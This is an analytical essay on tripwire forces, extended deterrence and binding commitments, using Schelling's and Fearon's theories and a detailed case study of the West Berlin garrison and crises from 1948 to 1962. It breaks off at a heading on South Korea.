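# Tripwire forces, extended deterrence and the case for binding commitments

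## The commitment problem and the logic of a tripwire

Extended deterrence is the practice of threatening a response to prevent an attack on another country. It became central to American defence policy after 1945, when the United States promised to fight on behalf of dozens of allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. To back the promise, it kept soldiers in some of the places most open to attack. Where those soldiers were too few to stop an invading army or slow it much, strategists called them a tripwire force, reasoning that the soldiers' deaths would bring the United States into the war.

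The Harvard economist Thomas Schelling developed the theory behind tripwire forces. He argued that a government can make a promise to fight more believable by giving up the option of breaking it. The idea spread from nuclear strategy to the study of alliances, constitutions and exchange-rate policy. Reiter (2025) doubts that it describes what governments do, arguing in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states almost always keep a way out.

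### Why a promise to fight for others is hard to believe

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling observed that nobody doubts that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. The two commitments differ in credibility, which is how likely an adversary thinks it is that the other side will carry out a threat or keep a promise. A country that fights for its own territory hardly seems to be making a choice. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, no one imagined that he had sat up all night working out whether it was worth it. Britain's declaration of war over Poland, by contrast, was a policy, which a government can reconsider.

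Several things made the United States look especially likely to reconsider its promises. No world government could enforce them. Voters might refuse to support a distant war, as many Americans believed British and French voters had done in the 1930s. Above all, the Soviet Union soon had nuclear weapons too, and by the 1950s both sides were building hydrogen bombs hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. In 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced a policy of "massive retaliation", under which even minor aggression against an ally might lead to general nuclear war. Reiter recounts that Schelling, like others at the time, worried that this policy left Washington to choose between suicide and surrender. An adversary that expected Washington to choose surrender would not take the threat seriously.

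Critics have continued to make this complaint since the Cold War. Defense Priorities (2025), a think tank that wants the United States to shed many of its commitments, argues that a nuclear guarantee to allies strains credibility because the guarantor risks annihilation for someone else's sake, especially when the ally's fate is not vital to the guarantor. One can accept this diagnosis without agreeing that the United States should shed commitments. Schelling accepted most of it and asked what a government could do about the problem.

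The United States could in principle have matched the Soviet and Chinese armies man for man. But the American public would not pay for that after 1945, and President Eisenhower thought the attempt would damage American democracy. So the problem became how to make a threat believable when carrying it out would be terrible for everyone, including the country making it.

### Gaining by giving up choices

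In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treated most conflicts as a kind of bargaining. The two sides want different things, but they also share an interest in avoiding some outcomes, and a threat relies on that shared interest. It succeeds when nobody has to carry it out. On this view, deterrence is the skill of exploiting force without using it, and it depends on what the adversary expects the defender to do.

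That forecast can make an option harmful to whoever holds it. Someone choosing alone loses nothing by having an extra option, since he can ignore it. But an attacker who sees that a defender can retreat will expect him to do so and will keep advancing. If the defender burns the bridge behind him, the attacker has to consider what happens if this army can only fight. In a 1956 article, Schelling had already advised a government that wants the greatest credibility "to leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion".

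Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), illustrate the burnt bridge with a numerical example. Two countries in a crisis must each escalate or hold back without knowing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both escalate, each gets −5. The game has three equilibria. In the one Slantchev takes as the reasonable picture of a crisis, each country escalates with a probability of 20%. At that rate, either move gives the other country −0.2 on average, so neither can do better by changing. Disaster comes 4% of the time, the status quo survives 64% of the time, and one side gives way in the remaining 32%.

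If the second country visibly destroys its own ability to hold back, the first country can either hold back and get −1 or escalate and get −5, so it holds back. The second country then gets 1 instead of an expected −0.2, purely because it has fewer options.

Burning the bridge works only if the adversary sees it burn, believes that nobody can rebuild it, and is still free to stop. If both countries burn their bridges before either has seen the other do it, both end up with −5, because they hold incompatible commitments, binding positions that two parties cannot both honour without conflict. (Writers on AI bargaining call the rush to commit first a commitment race.) Schelling borrowed the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law for the position in which only one party can still prevent a collision. The advantage often goes to the party that arranges things to its liking and leaves the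 last clear chance to the other. Schelling found the same idea in Xenophon, the Greek commander who placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine when he wanted to discourage an attack, and who left the enemy a way of escape when he had to attack.

### What the soldiers are for

A country defending an ally overseas cannot commit itself by burning a bridge behind its army. It can say that it will fight, but Schelling thought words were rarely enough. When the American government asked Congress for authority to station divisions in Europe in peacetime, its spokesmen openly argued that the troops were there not to defend against a superior Soviet army but to leave Moscow in no doubt that an attack on Europe would automatically involve the United States. Schelling took this to mean that the troops created an intention to fight, though it would be more natural to read it as saying that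 they merely displayed one. Whether or not Washington wished to fight for Europe, it could not stand aside while the Soviet army overran so many American soldiers that it could not accept their defeat. His favourite illustration was the small garrison in West Berlin.

A treaty alone seemed too weak to solve the commitment problem. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) recalls that France made excuses to avoid honoring its alliance with Czechoslovakia in 1938. Advocates of tripwires thought that a government would find it much harder to abandon a commitment after its own soldiers had been killed. The same article defines a tripwire force as one that cannot shift the local balance of power, meaning the relative strength of the forces at the place of attack before reinforcements arrive. This definition matters for testing the theory because a garrison large enough to win, or to hold on for weeks,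 may deter an attacker simply through its ability to fight.

In Slantchev's account, the soldiers serve a purpose beyond being killed in an attack. They are also a "plate glass" window, which an intruder cannot get through quietly. To defeat even a modest American force in Europe, the Soviet army would have had to attack in such strength that its purpose was unmistakable. This was meant to counter salami tactics, in which an aggressor takes a prize in slices, each too thin to justify a war. Schelling compared these tactics to a child who is told to stay out of the water but first dips his feet, then stands up, then wades about at the same depth, and is soon swimming out of sight.

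It is debatable how well a tripwire solves the commitment problem. Slack, in a doctoral dissertation, argues that a tripwire can deter conventional war if strong reinforcements are ready behind it, but that a determined attacker then turns to violent and nonviolent moves that do not trip the wire. An attacker can also attempt a fait accompli, seizing the objective so fast that the defender must choose between accepting the loss and starting a larger war. A tripwire force does nothing to prevent the seizure. It is meant only to make accepting the loss unbearable, so whether it works depends on how the defender's government reacts after the soldiers are dead.

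Governments have other ways to bind themselves, mostly by staking their reputation. Schelling saw the Formosa Resolution, which Congress passed in 1955, as a public ritual aimed mainly at Moscow and Beijing. In his view, it left the United States unable to abandon Formosa (Taiwan) without an intolerable loss of prestige. Such commitments depend on one another. Washington had to react in one place because otherwise its adversaries would not believe that it would react in the next. For the same reason, it could not make such pledges for every small territory without making them all less credible.

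The country bound by a commitment does not always control it. Quemoy is a small island off the Chinese mainland that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held after they lost the civil war. The United States had little wish to take risks for it. Chiang then moved a large part of his best troops there, where evacuation under fire would have been very difficult, which made it hard for Washington to let the island fall. This was a shrewd use of Schelling's principle, but it embarrassed the Americans, and Schelling thought most of their officials would have been glad to see the island disappear.

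All these devices suit deterrence better than what Schelling called compellence, which means making an adversary do something or stop doing it. A tripwire takes effect only if the adversary acts. A state can use it to threaten damage out of all proportion to what it protects, because if the threat works the damage never comes. Forcing an adversary out of a place requires starting some action, setting a deadline and being able to stop when the adversary complies. The adversary also has to be seen giving in, whereas one that is deterred from attacking can claim that it never meant to attack.

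### How much belief is enough

A threat can work without being certain. Suppose that an attacker gains G if the defender lets it have the prize, loses C if the defender responds, and counts leaving things alone as 0. If it puts the chance of a response at p, an attack is worth

(1 − p) × G − p × C.

The attacker's expected payoff falls below zero once p is greater than G/(G + C). With G = 10 and C = 90, the threshold is 10%, so an attacker who sees even a one-in-eight (12.5%) chance of a response should not attack.

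The formula shows why nuclear threats appealed to governments that did not want to pay for large armies. Raising C from 90 to 990 lowers the threshold to 1%. But a war that costs the attacker 990 will probably cost the defender something comparable, and a defender with that much to lose is less likely to respond. So p, the attacker's belief that the defender will respond, also falls as C rises, and the formula doesn't show whether it falls faster than the threshold. Schelling's remedies all try to keep p from falling to zero when the response would be ruinous to the country that promised it.

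The same arithmetic shows why salami tactics can work. Suppose the attacker believes that grabbing the whole prize at once carries a 50% chance of war. The grab then has an expected value of 5 − 45 = −40, so the attacker would not try it. Now suppose it can take the prize in ten slices worth 1 each, and that the defender would go to war over any one slice only 0.5% of the time. A slice is worth taking if the risk of war is below 1/91, or about 1.1%, so the attacker takes every slice. It can get the whole prize this way with a total risk of war of about 5%.

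The calculation so far has given leaving things alone a value of zero. If peace is instead worth V to the attacker, the threshold becomes (G − V)/(G + C). A peace worth 5 halves it, from 10% to 5%. An attacker who expects to lose 20 by waiting, perhaps because it believes the other side is about to strike first, will hold back only if it puts the chance of a response above 30%. This is why Schelling insisted that a threat needs a matching assurance, because "one more step and I shoot" restrains nobody who expects to be shot anyway. Another way to deter a dissatisfied country, with little reliance on threats, is to make peace more valuable to it. Slantchev allows that this can work but warns that regular payments to an enemy may strengthen it. *Contra Schelling*, a recent critique, argues more broadly that coercion is becoming less effective and more costly, so strategists should re-examine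 the premise that arms are the main path to influence.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

So far "commitment" has covered two things that Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties hands by making it impossible or very damaging to back out of a commitment. Fearon's main case is the audience cost, the domestic penalty a leader suffers for making a threat and not following through. A leader sinks costs by spending resources now, for instance by mobilising troops, which shows resolve but leaves later choices open. Both are attempts to prove resolve by doing what an irresolute government would find too damaging or expensive. Slantchev notes elsewhere in his lectures that without such proof, tough states suffer because they cannot distinguish themselves from weak ones.

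Suppose a leader would be 15 better off giving way to a challenge than fighting. If she spends 5 on a mobilisation beforehand, the 5 is gone whatever she does, so she still prefers to give way by 15. Suppose instead that she makes a public pledge, and breaking it would leave her 20 worse off. Giving way is now worse than fighting by 5, so she fights. This makes the pledge persuasive, but also dangerous if the adversary attacks anyway. The mobilisation costs 5 whether or not a challenge comes, while she loses nothing by the pledge unless she is challenged.

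In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though the ability to tie hands brings a greater risk of war. They never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never create the costs and then fail to respond. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, and he listed this among the puzzles the model leaves unresolved.

Later work has weakened the case for the ranking. Slantchev argues that military moves sink costs and tie hands at once, because moving an army to the front costs money and also changes what its government will want to do next. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* models this dual effect and finds that bluffing becomes possible again. *Signaling or Safeguarding* objects that Fearon treated mobilisation as purely a sunk cost, although mobilised troops are useful if war comes. A risk-averse government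 that doubts deterrence will work may sensibly prefer a signal that also prepares it for war.

The objection is strongest against large deployments and weakest against very small ones. A few hundred soldiers are of little use in a major war and cost little to keep. If they deter anyone, it must be because their deaths would bind their government, which makes the pure tripwire one of the clearest cases of tying hands in military policy. But if their deaths would bind the government only weakly, the tripwire has no other way to deter an attack.

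### What a commitment does to the risk of war

A simple calculation shows the danger in Fearon's result. The risk of a major war is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that the attack spreads. A binding commitment is supposed to lower the first chance, but by definition it raises the second. Suppose that without a commitment the chance of an attack over some period is 20%, and the chance that it spreads is 30%. The table compares this with two cases in which a commitment raises the chance of spreading to 90%, one where it deters well and one where it deters less well. For simplicity, it also assumes that the attacker takes the ally if the attack does not spread. All the figures are invented.

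| | Chance of attack | Chance that it spreads | Risk of major war | Risk of losing the ally without a major war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No binding commitment | 20% | 30% | 6% | 14% |
| Commitment that deters well | 3% | 90% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Commitment that deters less well | 8% | 90% | 7.2% | 0.8% |

In both of the lower rows the commitment prevents most attacks, but it cuts the risk of major war by more than half in one and raises it in the other. It raises the risk if the probability of attack remains above about 6.7%. If a commitment triples the chance that an attack spreads, it must cut the chance of attack to less than a third of its original level to make major war less likely.

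A government might still choose the bottom row. Compared with no commitment, it adds 1.2 percentage points to the risk of a major war and takes 13.2 points off the risk of losing the ally. The trade is worthwhile only if a major war is less than eleven times as bad as losing the ally. Tying hands could therefore be better on average even though it is more dangerous. A ratio below eleven is easy to imagine with conventional armies but much harder to imagine when both sides have large nuclear arsenals. The case for binding oneself then has to rest on the commitment deterring very well.

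If a 10% chance of a response is enough to deter the attacker, so is a 30% chance, and raising it to 90% adds danger without deterring anyone new. This is a problem for the theory. Tying hands helps only against an adversary who wants the prize more than G = 10 suggests, fears the response less, or has badly underestimated the defender. Such adversaries have existed, but the value of the commitment then depends on facts about a particular adversary, which game theory cannot supply.

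### Three questions for the historical record

Peace in a place with a tripwire force is weak evidence that the tripwire kept the peace. Crediting the commitment requires checking in each case whether it removed the defender's choice about whether to fight, whether the adversary wanted to attack, and whether the commitment or military strength deterred the attack.

Commitments vary in how much choice they leave a government. Some leave very little. In April 1940, Switzerland issued an order to every soldier declaring that the country would fight if attacked and that any indication to the contrary, from any source, was enemy propaganda. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise on an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it. Most commitments to allies are much less binding. Schelling thought that deterrence usually fails because someone has spotted an option that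 the defender forgot to close. The deaths of soldiers do not physically compel a president to act, so historians have to look for what leaders believed they would be free to do.

The adversary's wishes are harder to establish. Political scientists speak of general deterrence when an adversary never seriously considers attacking, as opposed to being stopped in a crisis. This kind of success leaves the least evidence and is easy to confuse with lack of interest. Schelling conceded that the Russians need not have agreed that NATO kept them from conquering Western Europe, "and no one can be sure". Looking only at open crises does not help much. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, pointed out that states choose which disputes to enter. An adversary who finds a commitment convincing tends not to start a dispute, while one who starts a dispute has usually decided to go ahead despite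 the visible commitment. A count of crises will therefore make firm commitments look weaker than they are. It is at least as tempting to make the opposite mistake and count every quiet year as a success. If the true chance of an attack was 1% all along, a commitment could reduce it very little, and in the arithmetic above it could only make matters worse by raising the chance that an accident or a border clash would spread.

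Forces that show commitment usually add military strength too, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of the two deterred an attack. By the late 1950s both Dulles and Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, wanted forces in Europe strong enough to resist a full-scale conventional attack, so that the Soviet Union would have to choose between failing and starting a nuclear war itself. Schelling quoted both men with approval, as examples of leaving the last clear chance to the enemy. But forces of that size would also shift the local balance of power, and an attacker might hold back simply because it expected to lose. Slack's argument about reinforcements raises the same difficulty for small garrisons, because the attacker may be deterred by the army that would arrive afterwards.

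## West Berlin, 1948 to 1962

The idea of a tripwire is famous mostly because of West Berlin. After the Second World War the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied part of Germany and a sector of its capital, Berlin. The city lay more than a hundred miles inside the Soviet part, so the three Western sectors were surrounded by what soon became East Germany. More than two million people lived in those sectors, and their supplies from the West came along a few roads, railways, canals and air corridors. Soviet forces could close the ground routes whenever they chose.

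By the 1960s some 12,000 Allied troops served in West Berlin, about 7,000 of them American. The core of the American garrison was two battle groups of the 6th Infantry, which practised riot control as well as urban combat, according to an account published by the CIA. Nobody in Washington expected the troops to hold out. As George and Smoke explain in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), West Berlin was a military liability that local forces could not defend, but Western governments thought that losing it would demoralise the whole alliance.

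### Schelling's reading

Schelling asked what 7,000 Americans, or 12,000 Allied soldiers, could do against the Red Army. "Bluntly, they can die," he answered, and in a way that meant the fighting would not stop there. The garrison stood for the pride and honour of the United States, so Washington could not leave its destruction unanswered. He ranked West Berlin among the most impregnable outposts of modern times and noted that the Soviets had not dared to cross its frontier.

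West Berlin suited his argument unusually well. The troops had nowhere to retreat to, so a government under pressure could not quietly give up a few miles. The area was also so small that even a minor encroachment would be hard to overlook, which ought to defeat salami tactics. The garrison's strength could not explain the peace, since the Soviet forces around the city would certainly have won a local battle. Soviet leaders complained about the city throughout those fourteen years and twice set a deadline for changing its status, but their forces never started that battle.

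Some American officials seem to have reasoned as Schelling did. A participant in early war games told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that American leaders tended to think the Soviets would not dare annihilate American troops, because the United States would then have to retaliate and matters might get out of hand. The participant also recalled that players found it much easier to imagine the Soviets sending East German troops against the Americans than sending their own.

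### The blockade and the airlift

The Soviet Union first tested the Western position in June 1948, when it closed the land and water routes to West Berlin. According to George and Smoke, Moscow hoped to make the Western powers choose between staying in Berlin and creating an independent West German state. The Western powers instead supplied the city by air, on a scale few had thought possible, and Moscow lifted the blockade in the spring of 1949.

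The Western soldiers in the city did not prevent the blockade, which the Soviets could impose without shooting at them. The airlift then shifted the last clear chance to avoid a war from the Western powers to Moscow, because Soviet forces would have had to fire on transport aircraft to stop it. Moscow let the planes through. Reiter argues in the *Introduction* (2025) to his book *Untied Hands* that Moscow also did not try to raise the risk of an accidental war by sending its own planes dangerously close to Western ones.

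*Alliance Relations and Berlin* (AICGS, 2021) quotes a 1948 letter in which General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, conceded that holding Berlin was not practicable. He wanted to stay anyway, because the city had become "a symbol of the American intent" and the United States would lose its prestige in Germany and Europe if it left.

George and Smoke date the firm American commitment to West Berlin from the blockade of 1948–49, which makes it hard to credit the later peace to the garrison. By 1949 the United States had publicly staked its reputation on the city, and it would have suffered badly from abandoning it even if no American soldiers had been there to be killed. The soldiers may have strengthened the commitment, but we cannot tell from Berlin what effect they would have had on their own.

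### Khrushchev's first deadline

By 1958 the city had become a serious problem for the Soviet Union. East Germany was losing its workforce because people could still cross from East to West Berlin. Radchenko (2021), in *The Berlin Crisis, Ukraine, and the 5 Percent Problem*, puts the exodus at some 250,000 people in 1957 alone, with young professionals especially likely to leave. Zubok (1993), in *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)*, used newly opened Soviet files to describe a second worry. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev thought that West Germany was growing rich, might acquire nuclear weapons, and could end up absorbing East Germany.

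On 27 November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to withdraw their troops from West Berlin and make it a "free city". Otherwise he would hand control of the access routes to East Germany. He argued that resistance would be pointless. If East Germany closed the routes, the West would have to accept the loss or try to reopen them by force, and Soviet conventional forces would defeat the attempt. The West would then have to accept defeat or use nuclear weapons, and it could no longer expect to win a nuclear war because, he claimed, Soviet missiles had ended American superiority.

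Under this plan, East German officials would lower a barrier across a road. Nobody would attack the garrison, so the Western powers would have to fire first. George and Smoke call this "designing around" American deterrence. They also stress that Khrushchev had picked a risk he could reduce at any time. The note was vague about what would happen when the six months ended, and one passage could mean that negotiations only had to begin by then.

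Eisenhower's government was just as anxious to keep control. On 14 November, two weeks before the note arrived, Soviet personnel held three American army trucks outside Berlin for eight and a half hours. General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, proposed sending a test convoy and using minimum force to rescue it if the Soviets detained it too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to send it at once. Eisenhower sympathised, but he suspended all convoys while he consulted the allies. The convoys resumed before the end of the month without incident. On 26 November Dulles, the secretary of state who had announced massive retaliation, told reporters that he could accept East German officials at the checkpoints as "agents" of the Soviet Union.

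Khrushchev was also sending reassurances. Soon after the ultimatum, a KGB officer in Washington passed Vice-President Nixon a note saying there would be no war over Berlin. In January the Soviet deputy prime minister, Anastas Mikoyan, told Eisenhower much the same. Zubok considers the ultimatum 90 percent improvised, because the foreign ministry produced draft treaties only on Christmas Eve. George and Smoke, who had no access to the Soviet files, thought the ultimatum's vagueness was carefully planned. Either way, Khrushchev had left himself a way out, and he used it. He obtained a foreign ministers' meeting and the promise of a summit, and the deadline passed almost unnoticed in May 1959.

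George and Smoke count this as a partial success for deterrence. The Soviet Union did not close any roads, but its threat to do so led the Western governments to negotiate and offer concessions, which Moscow turned down in the hope of better ones.

### The Wall

Khrushchev waited for a new American president. At his meeting with John F. Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, he demanded a settlement and called his decision to sign a separate treaty with East Germany "firm and irrevocable". Kennedy replied in a televised speech on 25 July. In Zubok's summary, Kennedy warned that any unilateral Soviet action against West Berlin would mean war, and announced military preparations to make the warning believable. The two leaders' commitments were now incompatible, at least on paper. If Khrushchev signed the treaty and East Germany used its new powers to shut the Western forces out, one of them would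 have to break his word or they would have to fight.

Walter Ulbricht, who ruled East Germany, offered a way round this. At a Warsaw Pact meeting in March, he had proposed closing the border inside Berlin, but the other communist leaders objected and Khrushchev sided with them. A paper published by the CIA follows the historian Hope Harrison in calling the Wall almost wholly an East German project. Zubok agrees that the idea was Ulbricht's, but says Khrushchev consented in the days after Kennedy's speech. Khrushchev kept the plan secret even from most of his colleagues.

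On 13 August East German forces strung barbed wire around West Berlin, and later replaced it with concrete. The Western governments protested but did nothing more. In October a dispute over access at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall, brought American and Soviet tanks face to face, until both sides pulled back. Khrushchev never signed the treaty. When Ulbricht seemed inclined to stir up trouble along the Wall the following year, Moscow instructed him to clear any action concerning West Berlin with the Soviets first. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a Soviet diplomat suggested putting pressure on West Berlin, and Khrushchev sharply refused.

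### An attack that nobody planned

Schelling inferred that the garrison had deterred an invasion. In *The Truth About Tripwires*, the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast object that there was no invasion to deter. They report that Soviet and East German records, unavailable in the West when Schelling wrote, contain no plan by Stalin in 1948 or by Khrushchev later to take West Berlin by force. Leaders in Moscow and East Berlin discussed how to prop up the East German economy, stop the refugees, win recognition from the West and perhaps close the access routes. In June 1959 Khrushchev remarked in private that it was not worth pushing the West to the wall. In the summer of 1961, when Warsaw Pact officials considered military matters, they asked whether they could deter NATO from reacting to a closed border.

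Reiter and Poast go too far when they add that nobody discussed an invasion even as a contingency. Zubok found a June 1960 report in which a Soviet diplomat said that at least seventy percent of the activists in East Germany's ruling party were ready to storm West Berlin, with Soviet troops leading the way. That October the East German government asked Moscow for aid to replace the West German trade it expected to lose after a peace treaty or a seizure of West Berlin. In November Khrushchev told Ulbricht that Soviet forces would not move into the city under any circumstances. He said they would crowd the Western powers out gradually, "but without war". The activists may only have been boasting, and a request for aid is not a military plan, but some East Germans did have the idea of taking the city by force.

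Schelling could still be right if the absence of plans was a result of general deterrence. If Soviet leaders had concluded years earlier that an attack on the garrison would start a world war, their staffs would have had little reason to plan such an attack. The table shows how much evidence the missing plan can provide by comparing three explanations of the peace that an observer might have thought equally likely before the archives opened. The probabilities of finding no plan under each explanation are invented.

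| Explanation | Probability before looking | Chance of finding no plan if it is true | Probability after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders had no wish to take the city by force | 33% | 90% | 50% |
| They would have liked to, but had long since ruled it out as too dangerous | 33% | 80% | 44% |
| They prepared an attack and drew back during a crisis | 33% | 10% | 6% |

Given these figures, the archives all but rule out a last-minute retreat. Reiter and Poast have therefore refuted the more dramatic version of Schelling's story, in which the Red Army is eager to attack and the garrison holds it back. The archives give little help in deciding whether the Soviets lacked interest in the city or were held back by general deterrence, because either would leave the files empty. The reasons Soviet leaders gave each other are better evidence on that question, since a leader with no interest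 in the city would have little reason to mention the danger of an American response.

### What Khrushchev was afraid of

Khrushchev often mentioned the danger of war. In April 1961 he told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that no Western statesman was stupid enough to start a war over a peace treaty with East Germany. He was less certain among his colleagues before the Vienna summit, where Radchenko quotes him putting the chance of avoiding war at more than 95 percent. He called America the most dangerous of the Western powers because, in his view, its decisions had no logic and depended on pressure groups and chance.

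Kennedy's speech in July increased Khrushchev's doubts. At a meeting of communist leaders in early August, Khrushchev described the United States as a barely governed state whose young president was too much of a lightweight to control the forces around him, which made war possible. He spoke almost fondly of Dulles, who would go to the brink of war but could be trusted to stop there. Zubok concludes that Khrushchev worried more about an accidental or spontaneous war than about the balance of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet Union could quickly have won a military confrontation over West Berlin, but that this would have been only the start. There would have been shooting, and "war might have broken out".

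Memoirs are self-serving, and Khrushchev had reason to present a retreat as prudence. Zubok also warned in 1993 that the most important Kremlin files were still closed, so no account of Khrushchev's role could be definitive. But the private remarks from before and during the crisis agree with the memoir and are hard to explain by simple lack of interest. The evidence favours general deterrence for 1960 and 1961, at least, but is much thinner for Stalin in 1948.

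Khrushchev, however, was deterred because he found the American government unpredictable, whereas a tripwire is supposed to work because the defender's response is predictable. In the conversations that Zubok and Radchenko report, he talks about Kennedy, Wall Street, the Pentagon and the American Senate, and hardly mentions the soldiers in Berlin. His fear is closer to what Schelling called brinkmanship than to a tripwire. In brinkmanship, a state gains leverage from a risk of war that neither side fully controls.

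The garrison may still have mattered for a simpler reason. Khrushchev assumed that taking the city would involve shooting because Western soldiers were stationed there. East German police might have occupied an undefended West Berlin in a morning and presented the world with a fait accompli. Twelve thousand troops made a bloodless seizure impossible, whether or not anyone believed that their deaths would force an American president to respond.

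Economic risks, as well as fear of war, held Khrushchev back. In late 1960 he discovered how heavily East Germany depended on trade with West Germany. When he offered to sign the separate treaty in 1961, Ulbricht declined because he feared a Western economic blockade. Relations with China gave Khrushchev a reason to stand firm, since he did not want Beijing to see him back down. Zubok thinks he found it easier to wind the crisis down after he gave up on a compromise with the Chinese in the autumn of 1961.

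The Wall probably did as much as any of this. In the formula from the previous section, an attacker should hold back if the chance of a response is above G/(G + C). If forcing the West to accept the treaty was worth 10 to Khrushchev (G) and a war would have been a loss of 190 (C), the threshold was a 5% risk of war. But if the Wall gave him 8 of the 10 by stopping the refugees, only 2 remained to be won, and the threshold fell to about 1%. An American threat too weak to deter him in June could have been enough by September, even if he found it no more believable.

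### Moves that did not touch the garrison

Schelling thought that West Berlin was too small for salami tactics. He was right about the city itself, but the Soviet Union and East Germany used these tactics on the routes into it. They held up trucks, slowed barges with new inspections and tried to impose new restrictions on flights. Soviet fighters also buzzed Allied aircraft in the approved air corridors. According to the CIA account, Soviet fighters forced down an American transport plane that had strayed off course in May 1960, and the Soviets released the plane and its crew a few days later. None of these actions obliged the United States to fight, which is consistent with Slack's argument about adversaries who avoid the tripwire.

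The Wall was a far larger move of the same kind. East German workers and soldiers built it on their own side of the line, so nobody had to fire on a Western soldier. Soviet intelligence had learned from a Western meeting in Paris in early August that the allies were not ready to risk a war over West Berlin. At that meeting Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, proposed economic sanctions. Khrushchev could therefore be fairly confident that the West would tolerate a barrier that left its troops alone.

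Radchenko sees the Wall as a human tragedy that helped to avoid a worse one. That is a reasonable verdict on 1961, but it complicates any praise for the garrison. If the American commitment ruled out using force against West Berlin, it also steered the communist governments towards imprisoning East Germans, who bore the burden of the peace without any say in it.

### Did Washington mean to tie its hands?

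Reiter's book *Untied Hands* shifts the focus from the adversary to the defender. He argues that governments dislike giving up the freedom to stay out of what he calls the wrong war, and that they keep that freedom even when giving it up would make their threats more believable. To show resolve, they prefer to sink costs. On this view, many of the commitments that Schelling considered binding only appeared to be.

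Reiter states the limits of his thesis. He accepts that some methods of tying hands might work, and says that leaders avoid some of them for that reason. He also accepts that governments do bind themselves, though rarely and no more tightly than they must. He confines the argument to promises to go to war, where a mistake can be ruinous, and excludes constitutions and sentencing rules, where rigidity does less harm. He does think that tripwires are a poor tool, since adversaries often doubt that a small number of deaths would provoke a larger war.

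In the chapter on tripwires in *Untied Hands* (2025), Reiter argues that no president from Truman to Kennedy sent small contingents to Europe so that soldiers' deaths would force the United States to fight. A short summary of the book lists the Berlin garrison among the deployments that scholars have misread as tripwires. Reiter adds that in the crises of 1958–59 and 1961, when American officials saw that such deaths might drag the country into an unwanted war, they took steps to make them less likely. Eisenhower's suspension of the convoys and Dulles's willingness to deal with East German guards both fit this account.

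George and Smoke disagree with Reiter about the purpose of the troops, writing that the West intended its garrisons to be just large enough that the Soviets could take the city quickly only with a large, unmistakable attack. Reiter has the advantage of decades of declassified documents. He is surely right about how the deployment began, because American soldiers came to Berlin in 1945 as occupiers, before anyone needed a tripwire. But governments can find new uses for old deployments, and by the 1950s keeping the soldiers there was a separate decision.

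Schelling's theory does not require that the soldiers were sent as hostages. If their deaths would leave a president no choice, they would do so whatever his reasons for posting them. Reiter's evidence lends this part of the theory some support. Officials who work to keep soldiers alive because their deaths might start a war must believe the deaths would be hard to ignore. Whether the public reacts that way is a separate question. The surest way to escape the danger was to bring the garrison home, but none of the three presidents did. They kept the exposed troops there and tried to manage the situation around them, which suggests that the government accepted a loosely binding commitment and was careful not to test it.

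Kennedy's speech comes closer to deliberate hand-tying than the garrison does, and Khrushchev certainly read it that way. He told the communist leaders in August that if Kennedy drew back from the brink, "he will be called a coward". This is what Fearon calls an audience cost. Gleditsch, reviewing Reiter's book, observes that the lack of clear cases in which voters punished a leader for backing down ought to worry believers in audience costs. That concern is justified, but an adversary who expects the punishment may be deterred even if voters would never have imposed it. The speech also left Kennedy plenty of leeway. His pledge covered only West Berlin, so it did not oblige him to act when the barbed wire went up on the eastern side of the line.

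Khrushchev's pledge fits Reiter's argument better. Zubok writes that Khrushchev tied his hands by promising the treaty, and Khrushchev had told Kennedy in person that the decision was irrevocable. He dropped it a few months later, and as far as Zubok knew, his successors never criticised his handling of Berlin. The conflict between the two commitments of 1961 ended peacefully because Khrushchev's turned out not to bind him.

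### How close the crises came to war

Reiter also believes that the Berlin crises were much less dangerous than their reputation suggests. In *Brinkmanship* (2025), another chapter of the book, he finds that crises since 1945 have almost never escalated into war inadvertently. In the few that did, no state had created the risk on purpose to make a commitment believable. He takes this as evidence that leaders want to control escalation and can. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion of historical scholarship, cites a similar doubt from Marc Trachtenberg, who argued that the theory of inadvertent war rests to an extraordinary degree on one interpretation of the July Crisis of 1914.

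The record of peace since 1945 is reassuring, but it does not show that the risk in any one crisis was tiny. Suppose the superpowers went through ten serious crises, each with a 5% chance of ending in an unintended war. The chance that all ten would end peacefully is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Khrushchev's estimate before Vienna could therefore have been correct for all ten, and the peaceful outcome would still not be surprising. A larger sample of crises would be better evidence, but most of the disputes in it would not involve two nuclear powers with troops in the same city. Reiter's case is therefore stronger where he can show from documents what leaders did to keep control.

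Both sides of the argument can cite the tank confrontation at Checkpoint Charlie. Soviet intelligence had wrongly told Khrushchev that Clay, who was back in Berlin, was ready to storm the Wall. Khrushchev guessed that Kennedy was not behind any such plan and contacted him, and the two leaders quickly ended the confrontation. Reiter can fairly point out that both men wanted to stop and knew how. But Khrushchev was relying on a false report, and if he had also guessed wrong about Kennedy, he would have been preparing to meet an American attack that nobody in Washington had ordered.

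## South Korea: troops withdrawn in 1949, troops kept after 1953

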